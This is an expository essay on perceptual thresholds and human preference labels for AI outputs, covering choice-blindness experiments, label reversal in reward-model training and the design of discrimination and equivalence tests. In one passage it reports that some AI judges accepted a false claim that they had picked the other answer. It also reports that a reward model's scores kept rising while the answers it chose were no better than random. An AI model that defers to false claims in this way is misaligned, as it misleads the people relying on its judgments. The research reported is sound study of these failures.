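In the trial, Google sent a random fraction of requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version. Users could rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down. Over about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up share of ratings was 0.01 percentage points higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down share was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was significant. The two shares must add up to 100%, so both figures measure the same change and differ only because of rounding.

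This shows that the watermark had no effect only if enough people left a rating, and Dathathri and colleagues don't report how many did. Rating rates in other chat systems give some idea. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers rated about 0.6% of a chat tool's answers. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users rated 4.8% of a chatbot's messages. The table shows what Google's trial could have detected at those rates, assuming that the two versions received equal numbers of ratings and that about half were thumbs up.

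| Share of answers rated | Total ratings | Smallest difference in the thumbs-up share with a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 120,000 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 4.8% | 960,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 100% | 20 million | 0.07 percentage points |

Even the test in the first row is sensitive to small differences in average quality. If users give a thumbs up when their noisy impression of an answer exceeds a fixed standard, a difference of 0.9 points corresponds in Thurstone's simplest model to people preferring one version about 50.7% of the time. That is roughly a fortieth of a JND, too small for any individual user to notice reliably.

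But the trial measured only averages, so the share of thumbs up would have stayed the same if the watermark had made half of the answers slightly better and the other half slightly worse. Each user also saw only one version of an answer, so nobody could compare the two. People who rate answers may mostly be reacting to very good or very bad ones, in which case a slightly clumsier sentence would rarely affect the ratings.

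Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare a smaller model's watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If every question produced one vote for a winner, Lee's rule implies that the test could reliably detect a 53–47 split, and ties would make it less sensitive. The result is evidence that neither version was better on average, but it doesn't show that raters couldn't tell the answers apart, since they could often have seen that the wording differed.

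## Experiments on picks made without a noticed difference

When votes split evenly because nobody sees a difference, each voter has still picked an answer. In several experiments, such picks depended largely on the position of the options.

### Position effects among identical options

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, describe a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

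The researchers found the effect by accident while trying to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They suggest that people may have followed a shopper's habit of looking at everything before deciding, which would favour whatever they looked at last.

People don't always prefer the right-hand option. In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani review studies that found a preference for the middle, and add two of their own from a Japanese canteen and Japanese supermarkets. In Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues' *Order in Choice*, people tasted several glasses of the same wine, believing the wines were different, and named their favourite.

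| Identical options | Favoured position | Its share of choices | Share if position had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of stockings | Rightmost | 40% | 25% |
| Groceries in three rows, California | Middle | 52% | 33% |
| Groceries in two rows, Japan | Right | 54% | 50% |
| Chopsticks in three bins, Japan | Right | 46% | 33% |
| Two glasses of wine | First tasted | About 70% | 50% |

Some of these habits have a simple physical cause. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to take goods from a shelf with the other. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the far left.

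Reading order might explain a preference between two letters on a screen, though reaching can't. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel points out that people read the items on a menu one at a time even though they can see them all at once. Choosing between two drafts on a screen may therefore be more like choosing between samples tasted in turn than between items on a shelf.

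The results of tastings also vary. Knowledgeable wine drinkers favoured the first glass too, and in series of four or five they also favoured the last. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that these drinkers kept comparing each new glass with their current favourite, so each new glass had a chance to replace it. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of a televised baking competition favoured the first dish in blind tastings. But *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, by Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, found that people favoured the last whisky across 136 real tastings of seven whiskies each. The dishes and whiskies did differ, so those results show only that position still matters when there are differences to taste. Nobody could use them to predict which of two AI drafts has the advantage.

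### Secretly swapped faces and jams

People can also fail to notice that someone has given them the option they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, named this choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

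Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they pointed out afterwards are included. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen. For example, one person praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

Johansson and colleagues used one set of face pairs with an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and another with an average of 3.4, and found no difference in how often people detected swaps. If people had missed the swaps because they couldn't tell the faces apart, they should have missed more in the more similar set. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of swaps at the time. Neither the similarity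 of the faces nor the gap in their attractiveness predicted which swaps people noticed. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a similar result for jams and teas. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Anyone can taste the difference between those jams, so a missed swap doesn't show that the difference was below the JND. The experiments also don't rule out an effect of similarity, since even the "similar" faces belonged to visibly different people. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) did find, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, that results depended strongly on how much two photographs differed in rated beauty.

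### Memory, trust and silence

To report a swap, a person has to remember their original choice, compare it with what they are now shown, and be willing to say that something is wrong. Researchers have tested each of these steps.

Forgetting seems to explain only part of the effect. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they tried to recall the originals. They recalled the exact rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the false rating less than 3% of the time. Some may have judged the face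 again instead of remembering their rating, but either way the false rating had not replaced their own opinion.

Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a computer version of the face experiment with a fake error message. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting to lacking the skills. On the next swap, 44% of people who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. Each group had only about 25 people, and the difference had faded by the last swap. Still, the faces were no easier to tell apart after the error message, so the change was in people's readiness to suspect a mistake.

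Finally, some people notice a swap but don't report it. Grassi and colleagues measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised, and found that they widened after swaps whether or not the person reported one. The researchers call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet. The pupil data alone probably don't support such a strong claim, because a brain can respond to a mismatch without the person being aware of it. But participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them.

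### Swapped AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, shown side by side. After half of the picks, Wu showed the participant one answer alone on a new page and asked why they had preferred it. Four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

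Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 noticed none.

Participants could no longer see both answers when the swap happened, so they had to rely on memory, and the heading told them that the answer was theirs. The experiment therefore didn't test how well people can tell AI answers apart. The answers also weren't near-copies, because Wu had left out pairs with almost identical text.

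The reasons that people gave are more informative:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

AI models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked the results. When participants missed a swap and gave a reason specific enough to trace, 62% of the reasons fitted the answer they had actually chosen. Those participants had seen a difference and remembered it. They may not have reread the text labelled as their choice.

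Wu argues that undetected swaps corrupt the training signal. But in ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the answers, and the system records the pick before asking for any explanation. A person who misses a swap may still have made a sound choice before it.

Participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence about the picks themselves. If everyone had the same chance of picking the better answer in every pair, that chance would be about 67%, which would put the typical pair below one JND. Differences in taste could also produce the same agreement rate.

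Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges by telling them, after they had picked an answer, that they had picked the other one. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their own written reasons were still in the conversation. When the models had given only a choice without reasons, four became much more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. So at least some of the models had relied on their earlier text to reject the claim, a record that the human participants didn't have.

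### Reversing the closest labels

In a linked experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers and trained reward models on the altered set. The table shows how often the smaller of two reward models ranked test answers the opposite way from a model trained on the original labels. Here a pair is "close" if a reward model gives its two answers similar scores.

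| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked the opposite way |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | 11% |
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Reversing half of all labels at random leaves no usable information, and reversing the labels on only the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage. Wu concludes that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, and warns that choice blindness is also most likely on these pairs. The evidence for that warning comes from the AI judges, since the experiment with people didn't measure how strong their preferences were.

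The result is surprising if labels on close pairs are mostly guesses, because reversing a random label leaves it random. Suppose people pick the better answer in 55 of 100 close pairs and 95 of 100 clear ones. Reversing the labels leaves 45 correct labels in the first group and 5 in the second, so reversing the clear ones should do far more harm. Wu found the opposite, which suggests that the labels on the "close" pairs reflected a good deal of real preference. One possible reason is that the pairs were close by a reward model's scores, and a person may firmly prefer one of two answers that a small reward model scores almost equally. The experiment therefore doesn't show how useful labels are when people see no difference.

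Random guesses are less harmful than reversals because half of them match the label a careful person would have given. Replacing 60% of labels with guesses is therefore like reversing 30% at random, which lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels, equivalent to replacing about a third with guesses. Halving the gap for the larger model took twice as many reversals.

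With half the labels reversed, which amounts to guessing every time, the reward model selected answers that were no better than random ones. Wu had an AI system write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the reward model to select the best. The reward model's own scores for the selected answers still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

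### How much information one pick contains

Information theory gives a measure of how much a single pick tells an observer about which option is better. Suppose that either option is equally likely to be better beforehand, and that a person picks the better one with probability p, wherever it appears. The information in the pick, in bits, is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

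One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

| Chance of picking the better option | Information in one pick | Picks needed to add up to one bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 5 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 34 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Even at one JND (75%), a pick gives less than a fifth of a bit of information. Near 50%, the information is roughly 2.9 times the square of the preference margin, which matches the form of Lee's rule for the number of votes.

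A pick made without confidence can still contain some information. In the main series, Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence judgments contained about 0.04 and 0.12 bits each. But the two men knew exactly which quality to attend to, while a tenant who sees no difference between two letters may not know whether to look for tone, length or a missing date.

### Who settles the outcome

Suppose an AI system could write 1,000 different letters to the landlord, all equally likely, and shows the tenant two. Narrowing 1,000 down to two takes about nine bits of selection, and the tenant's pick adds one more. If the tenant has a 55% chance of picking the better letter, only 0.007 of that last bit depends on which letter is better.

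Display order can affect the choice much more than such a small difference in quality, which gives whoever sets the order considerable influence over the result. Suppose the tenant favours the first draft as strongly as the wine drinkers favoured the first of two glasses, and that this preference adds a fixed amount to the first draft's value in Thurstone's model. If the tenant would pick the better draft 55% of the time on quality alone, they would pick it 74% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second.

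When the difference between the drafts is too small for the tenant to notice, the outcome depends mostly on whoever produced them and on the order in which the tenant sees them. If neither draft asks for compensation, choosing carefully between them won't add the request. The tenant can still control the outcome, for example by editing a draft, rejecting both or asking for a letter that demands compensation.

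People may still come to feel that a nearly random pick reflects their own preference. After making their choices in Taya and colleagues' experiment, participants rated every face for attractiveness. They rated the faces they had chosen 0.91 standard deviations higher than the rejected ones when they had explained a genuine choice, but only 0.38 higher after a swap. Explaining why they had "chosen" a face apparently made them like it more. The effect was gone about two weeks later.

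### Unnoticed differences that matter and noticed ones that don't

A difference can be imperceptible without being inconsequential. The average cost of choosing between two options is

(1 − p) × L

where p is the chance of picking the better option and L is how much worse the other one turns out to be. Whether people notice the difference affects p, but L depends on what happens afterwards.

Suppose the clinic receives two versions of its twelve-page plan that differ in one figure. In one version, the clinic keeps copies of the old patient records for 90 days after the switch, and in the other it keeps them for 9 days. If one manager in ten notices the difference and picks the longer period, and the rest guess, managers choose the better plan 55% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of discovering a fault in the new system a month after the switch, and that repairing the records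 without the old copies would cost $200,000. Choosing the shorter period then costs an average of $10,000, which is L. Guessing costs the clinic $5,000 on average, and the managers' actual choices cost $4,500. If every manager noticed and understood the difference, the cost would be zero.

One of Wu's participants was comparing answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate", though it was false and would have misled anyone who relied on it.

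If the two plans lead to the same result, L is zero and a random pick does no harm, even if their wording is plainly different. Mantonakis and colleagues' tasters lost nothing by favouring the first glass, because the other glasses held the same wine. In such cases, taking the nearest option is sensible and careful comparison wastes time. But a manager who has missed the change from 90 days to 9 feels much the same as one whose two plans really are equivalent.

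A pick that does the chooser no harm can still mislead someone else. If a company compared two equally good chatbots by always showing the same one first, that chatbot would win about 70% of the votes if users favoured the first answer as strongly as the tasters favoured the first glass.

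## How to measure a threshold for complex outputs

The designer of an AI writing tool may want to know how different two drafts must be before a user's choice between them is meaningful. Weber could measure this threshold for weights because he knew how heavy each one was. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone can measure a threshold for letters and plans.

### Objections to a JND for texts

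Texts have no physical scale, but a researcher can make one by putting errors into copies of a sound text and counting them. The threshold is then a number of errors rather than an amount of quality, and some errors do more damage than others. But to measure a threshold, the researcher only needs to be able to rank the versions from best to worst. The count of planted errors doesn't depend on what readers think, unlike the sentiment scale that Kiritchenko and Mohammad had to build from people's answers.

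Quality also has many dimensions. One letter can be firmer than another but clumsier, and no single threshold covers both differences. A researcher can still measure one kind of difference at a time by keeping everything else the same, as food scientists do. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that if two samples also differ in their raw materials or production, a tasting can't show which change people noticed. But two texts that differ only in planted errors are less natural than two drafts from an AI system.

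Readers differ, so ideally a study would measure a threshold for each one. Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, put the number of trials needed for one reliable JND at 100 to 150. If each pair of texts takes three minutes, that is five to seven and a half hours per reader, so most studies of text will have to pool readers and report a threshold for the group.

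Finally, the threshold changes with the time available, the reader's expertise and the task, but it is misleading only if the researcher leaves out those conditions. Psychologists find the threshold for lifted weights useful even though it changes when people rest their arm on a bench. Similarly, a threshold for clinic managers who have five minutes per pair is what the designer of a tool for such managers needs.

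### Planting the errors

Before writing any test material, the researcher has to decide whether to test if people can tell two outputs apart or if they can tell which is better. The thresholds for these can be very different. The colleague who compared the clinic's two plans, for example, could see both dates but couldn't say which was better. Suppose the researcher wants to know how many errors it takes before managers reliably pick the sounder of two versions of a two-page summary.

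The researcher starts with an 800-word summary that has no known errors and writes about 40 errors that could be inserted into it. Each contradicts something else in the summary, so a careful reader can find it without outside knowledge. For example, a training session takes place after the switch it is meant to prepare for, or a total doesn't match its parts. Each error replaces about as many words as it adds, so the summary's length doesn't reveal the errors.

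The researcher then compares the clean summary with versions containing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 errors, doubling the number each time to cover a wide range with few levels. The researcher should draw the errors at random from the list for each pair, because otherwise a single glaring error could make the two-error version easier to spot than the four-error version.

A manager who has read the same summary ten times remembers it and no longer needs to compare the versions. The researcher therefore needs perhaps 20 different summaries, so that each manager sees each one only once, apart from a few deliberate repeats. Across all managers, every summary should appear equally often with each number of errors. The researcher should also point out the errors to a few people beforehand and ask which version they would rather have. If they don't mind an error, the researcher can't treat the version without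 it as better.

### Forced choice, same-or-different and triangle tests

In a *triangle test*, a person gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. A person who guesses will be right one third of the time. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives formulas that link the score on such tests to d′, the gap between two options measured in units of one option's noise. The table applies these formulas to a gap of one JND.

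| Question | Score from guessing | Score at one JND |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two has more errors? | 50% | 75% |
| Which of these three has the most errors? | 33% | 62% |
| Which of these three is the odd one out? | 33% | 41% |

The last two rows could involve the same three texts. When the question names the quality, a reader only has to pick the text that seems worst. In a triangle test, the reader has to find the odd one out by judging which two texts are most alike, and noise can easily make the altered text seem closer to one of the clean copies than the two clean copies seem to each other. A researcher would need about 30 forced choices between two texts, but about 330 triangle tests, to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-JND difference.

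These figures assume that readers form a noisy overall impression of each text, which is a better description of tasting soup than of comparing summaries. A manager who lays three summaries side by side and spots one changed date knows which is the odd one out. If managers either find a difference or guess, those who score 75% in forced choice find it half the time, and they would score 67% on the triangle test. Christensen considers this all-or-nothing model almost always unreasonable for tasting. For texts, which model fits better probably depends on how much of the wording the versions share.

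Triangle tests are most useful when nobody can name the difference in advance, or when neither version is better. A same-or-different task also works in those cases, but the answers depend on how readily a person says "different", as the image experiments showed. The managers have to pick the sounder summary, so a forced choice between two summaries is the best option for them.

### Identical pairs and repeated pairs

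Some pairs should contain two identical texts. In a same-or-different task, these pairs let the researcher correct for false alarms, as with the damaged image patches. If managers call 60% of altered pairs different but also 25% of identical ones, they noticed only about 47% of the alterations.

In a forced-choice test, pairs of identical outputs show whether people prefer one position. If managers pick the first of two identical summaries 60% of the time, Thurstone's model implies that at a gap of one JND they are right 82% of the time when the better summary comes first and 66% when it comes second. The average is 74%, close to the 75% expected without the bias, so putting the better summary first in half of the pairs almost cancels the bias. A researcher who always put it first would get a threshold that was much too low.

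The researcher should also show some pairs to the same manager twice, a few days apart and in the opposite order. If every manager has a 69% chance of being right on each pair, they will make the same pick twice 57% of the time. A much higher rate would mean the wrong picks aren't random. Some managers may reliably miss certain errors, or may have a reason for preferring the version with more errors.

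### Lapses and the fitted curve

Suppose the managers make the following percentages of correct choices. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.

| Planted errors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 52% | 58% | 69% | 81% | 92% |

The 75% point lies between four and eight errors. Since 75 is halfway between 69 and 81, the threshold is halfway between four and eight on a logarithmic scale, or √(4 × 8), which is about 5.7 errors.

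Interpolation uses only two of the five results. Fitting a curve uses all of them:

p(x) = g + (1 − g − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the number of errors, g is the score from guessing (0.5 for these managers, 1/3 in a triangle test), and F rises from 0 to 1. The lapse term λ lowers the top of the curve to allow for mistakes unrelated to the size of the difference. If λ is zero and F is a cumulative normal curve on the logarithmic scale, the fit gives 53%, 58%, 69%, 81% and 92%, and the threshold is again about 5.7.

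Leaving out λ can badly distort the fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give an example in which an observer gets the first 49 trials right at the easiest level, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. If the curve has to reach 100%, this mistake cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve so close to 100% at that level makes any error there extremely improbable. If λ can vary, the slope barely changes. Wichmann and Hill recommend letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and call the resulting estimates essentially unbiased when there are enough trials. In their simulations, 120 trials were too few for some designs, while 480 were enough. Prins tried to reproduce this result in 2012 and found significant biases, especially when the procedure chose each difficulty level based on the observer's earlier answers.

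A more direct check is to include a few pairs that anyone paying attention would get right, such as a summary and a copy with half its sentences scrambled. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors on 16 such "catch trials". One error in 16 implies that the person lapsed on about 12.5% of trials, because people who lapse still guess correctly half the time.

The managers' 92% at 16 errors doesn't show that they lapsed. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that people can fail a test's easiest items because those items are still hard. Some people may also have a ceiling well below 100%. In *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, some listeners could hardly do the task even at the largest difference in pitch, so the researchers allowed λ to be as high as 0.6. A manager who never checks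 sums will miss wrong totals however many there are, so a curve that has to reach at least 94% will misrepresent that manager's performance.

### The interval around the threshold

The managers' threshold of 5.7 errors means little without an interval. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for different numbers of picks, assuming the picks are independent and nobody lapses.

| Picks at each level | Total picks | 95% interval |
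|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 3.1 to 10.2 errors |
| 100 | 500 | 4.3 to 7.4 errors |
| 400 | 2,000 | 5.0 to 6.5 errors |

At three minutes a pair, the middle row takes 25 hours of reading, which 25 managers could finish in an hour each.

Real picks are rarely independent. People get tired, their attention varies, and some of the 25 managers are better at the task than others. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, explain that this variation makes standard intervals too narrow. They let the chance of a correct answer vary around the fitted curve from one block of trials to the next, and estimate the amount of variation from the data. If the results have twice the variance of independent picks, 100 picks at each level give only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval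 in the middle row widens to 3.9–8.2 errors.

The managers may also differ widely even when the interval is narrow. If half of them had a threshold of 3 errors and the other half a threshold of 10.7, the group would score 53%, 59%, 69%, 81% and 91%, almost exactly the same as a group in which everyone had a threshold of 5.7. With only 20 picks from each manager, the researcher can't estimate individual thresholds well, but can check whether the managers' total scores vary more than expected by chance.

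### Other readers, longer texts and Weber's law

Suppose the researcher repeats the study with copy editors, and then gives a new group of managers summaries that are twice as long.

| Planted errors | Managers, 800 words | Copy editors, 800 words | Managers, 1,600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 58% | 51% |
| 2 | 58% | 69% | 54% |
| 4 | 69% | 81% | 61% |
| 8 | 81% | 92% | 72% |
| 16 | 92% | 97% | 84% |
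| **75% point** | **5.7 errors** | **2.8 errors** | **9.5 errors** |

The copy editors notice a difference at half as many errors as the managers. In the longer summaries, the managers' threshold rises from 5.7 to 9.5 errors but falls from 0.71 to 0.59 errors per 100 words, so neither the number of errors nor their density alone predicts whether managers will notice. A researcher who tested only one length couldn't have found this and might have wrongly applied the 5.7-error threshold to a twelve-page plan.

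To test for Weber-like scaling, the researcher puts errors into both versions and measures how many extra errors one version needs before readers pick the other 75% of the time. For example, managers might need 5.7 extra errors when the better version has none, 7.0 when it has 5, 8.2 when it has 10 and 10.7 when it has 20. The JND would then be 5.7 plus a quarter of the number of errors in the better version, which is the form Fechner proposed for low intensities. If the JND stayed at 5.7 however many errors the better version had, there would be no Weber-like scaling. A strict version of Weber's law can't hold here, because it implies that readers would notice any error in a clean text.

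A growing JND could still come from either a compressed scale or growing noise. Aguilar and colleagues show that the two can produce identical thresholds, so no number of forced choices between two versions can distinguish them. The difference matters to an editor deciding whether to correct five errors in a text that has 25. If readers' impressions are only noisier, the correction improves the text for them as much as it would in a text with fewer errors, although they are less likely to notice it in a comparison.

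### Maximum likelihood difference scaling

Aguilar and colleagues propose a method that asks people to compare differences. The vision researchers Maloney and Yang introduced it in 2003 as *maximum likelihood difference scaling*. In its simplest form, a person sees three items in order, such as a mild, a medium and a firm letter, and says whether the second is further from the first or from the third. The model gives each letter a value Ψ and assumes that the person answers "the third" when

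(Ψ₃ − Ψ₂) − (Ψ₂ − Ψ₁) + noise

is above zero. A computer then finds the values and the amount of noise that make the person's actual answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1.

Suppose the three letters have values of 0, 0.35 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The two gaps are 0.35 and 0.65, so the person calls the second gap larger 93% of the time. If the middle letter had a value of 0.45, they would do so 69% of the time. The model estimates the spacing of the letters from how consistent such answers are.

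In simulations by Aguilar and colleagues, the method recovered the true scale whether the noise was constant or grew with the value, even where thresholds would have been identical. It failed mainly when the scale rose very steeply at the top and the noise was large, in which case it underestimated the lower values.

In *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance*, Maloney and Knoblauch (2020) describe an experiment on gloss, which depends on several physical properties at once. Six people compared ten black surfaces ranging from matte to very shiny. Perceived gloss rose quickly at first, levelled off and then rose again, so the difference in appearance between one surface and the next varied. The same could happen with ten successive revisions of a letter.

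The gloss researchers could at least order their surfaces with an instrument. No such instrument exists for feelings, but *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) reports that difference scaling measured the intensity of feelings much more precisely than ratings did, and precisely enough to test theories on individuals. For letters, a researcher could first use forced choices to establish the order and then use difference scaling to find the spacing. Readers who disagree about the order, perhaps because some care about firmness and others about politeness, need separate scales.

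Difference scaling doesn't replace the planted-error study, because it requires that people can tell neighbouring items apart. It can only predict the JND from the noise. If the noise is the same for every letter and comes only from people's impressions of the letters, the JND is about 0.39 times the noise in the comparison of gaps, or 0.08 in the example above. A researcher should check this prediction with a few forced choices.

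The method also takes a long time. Aguilar and colleagues simulated a design with ten items, which make 120 sets of three, and each set appears ten times. They estimate that people need two hours for these 1,200 judgments of simple images. At one minute per set of three short letters, the same number of judgments would take 20 hours. Six letters make only 20 sets, or 100 judgments with five repeats, but Maloney and Knoblauch note that most researchers use at least ten items and that nobody has systematically tested the method with fewer.

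The standard model also assumes that small differences add up to large ones. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) point out that a large difference may look smaller than the sum of the steps within it, and offer a version of the model that allows for this. The wording of the question may matter too. In *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, Shi and Eskew (2023) treat "which pair is more similar?" and "which pair is more different?" as separate tasks, and warn in their subtitle that similar is not always the opposite of different.

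### Showing that two outputs are indistinguishable

A company that has compressed its AI model may want to claim that users can't tell the compressed model's letters from the original's. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this. In *Relative Effects of Sensory Modalities and Importance of Fatty Acid Sensitivity*, people compared food samples with different fat levels. By taste alone, the sample with 2.5% fat didn't differ significantly from those with 5% and 10%, and the estimated differences were small, with d′ values of 0.32 and 0.40. The researchers still declined to call the samples similar, because the tests had only 35% and 46% power to detect a difference.

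An *equivalence test*, which food scientists call a similarity test, reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the researcher can claim similarity only if the results would be improbable under that assumption.

Two examples from the Technical University of Denmark show how the tests can combine. In both, 40% of people pick the odd one out in a triangle test, compared with 33% for guessing. If that is 40 people out of 100, the result isn't significantly better than guessing, but the researcher also can't rule out that 20% of people detect a difference, so the result is inconclusive. If it is 80 people out of 200 and the limit is 25% of people, both tests are significant, so some people detect a difference, but fewer than a quarter do.

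The company should set its limit in units that don't depend on the task, such as half a JND. Under Thurstone's model, a gap of half a JND gives 63% correct answers in forced choice but only 35.4% in a triangle test, where guessing gives 33.3%. If there is truly no difference, the company needs about 120 forced choices or about 4,600 triangle tests for a 90% chance of showing that the gap is below the limit. Getting 34 correct answers in 100 triangle tests would therefore be very weak evidence that the gap is below the limit.

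Forced choice saves so much effort only if the company can name the quality that might have gotten worse. Asking people which letter they *prefer* doesn't work, because they could see the difference every time and still split evenly between the two.

A successful equivalence test covers only the average, so it can miss rare errors. Suppose the compressed model gets the date wrong in one letter out of 50, everyone notices the error, and the other 49 letters are identical to the old ones. People would then identify the better letter 51% of the time, far below the limit of 63%. To catch such errors, the company would also need to look at the pairs on which people agree unusually often.

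### Response time and confidence

Response time and confidence are easy to record for each choice, but neither can replace a record of correct answers. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated foods twice, chose between pairs and said how confident they were. People were more confident when the two foods' ratings were further apart and when they had chosen quickly, so both measures carry some information about the gap between the ratings.

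But confidence was misleading in two ways. People who rated a food differently the second time chose less consistently but felt no less sure. People also felt surer when both foods were attractive, although their choices were no more consistent. If the same is true of drafts, someone choosing between two excellent letters will tend to be too confident that they have picked the better one.

In the planted-error study, the researcher can check confidence against the right answers. If managers are correct 60% of the time when they say they are guessing, they are noticing something they can't report, as Peirce and Jastrow did with their weights. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, almost half of the tasters picked the odd egg out of three, significantly more than the third expected from guessing, but only 55% of the correct tasters in one comparison and 48% in another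 were sure of their answer. The all-or-nothing model predicts roughly this split. If half of the answers are correct, a quarter of the tasters detected the difference and another quarter guessed right.

With long texts, response time mostly measures reading speed, so the researcher should compare each manager's time with their usual time for texts of the same length. Recording which parts of the text appeared on the screen is more useful. A manager who never scrolled to the second page couldn't have noticed the errors there, so their wrong pick reflects how much they read rather than how well they can tell the texts apart.

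### Differences that nobody planted

The managers' threshold of 5.7 applies to contradictions within a summary. They might notice a single insulting sentence immediately but never notice that the summary leaves out the cost of the new system. Careful reading can't expose a false statement that fits with everything else on the page, such as a wrong expiry date for the clinic's old licence. Measuring a threshold for "errors" in general would require a representative sample of the errors that AI systems make, and that sample would change with every new system.

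A researcher can plant several kinds of difference and measure a threshold for each. If the thresholds for wrong dates, wrong totals and missing steps were similar, the researcher could reasonably expect a similar one for wrong names. That expectation would be much less reasonable for tone or the strength of an argument, because readers may not agree on which version is better.

The managers in the study also know that one version usually has more errors, so they look for them. A manager who receives two summaries on an ordinary working day doesn't know this and may be thinking about the budget, so their threshold for contradictions is probably higher than 5.7. The researcher could estimate it by getting the managers' consent in advance, then adding a few altered pairs to their normal work without telling them which days or documents are affected.
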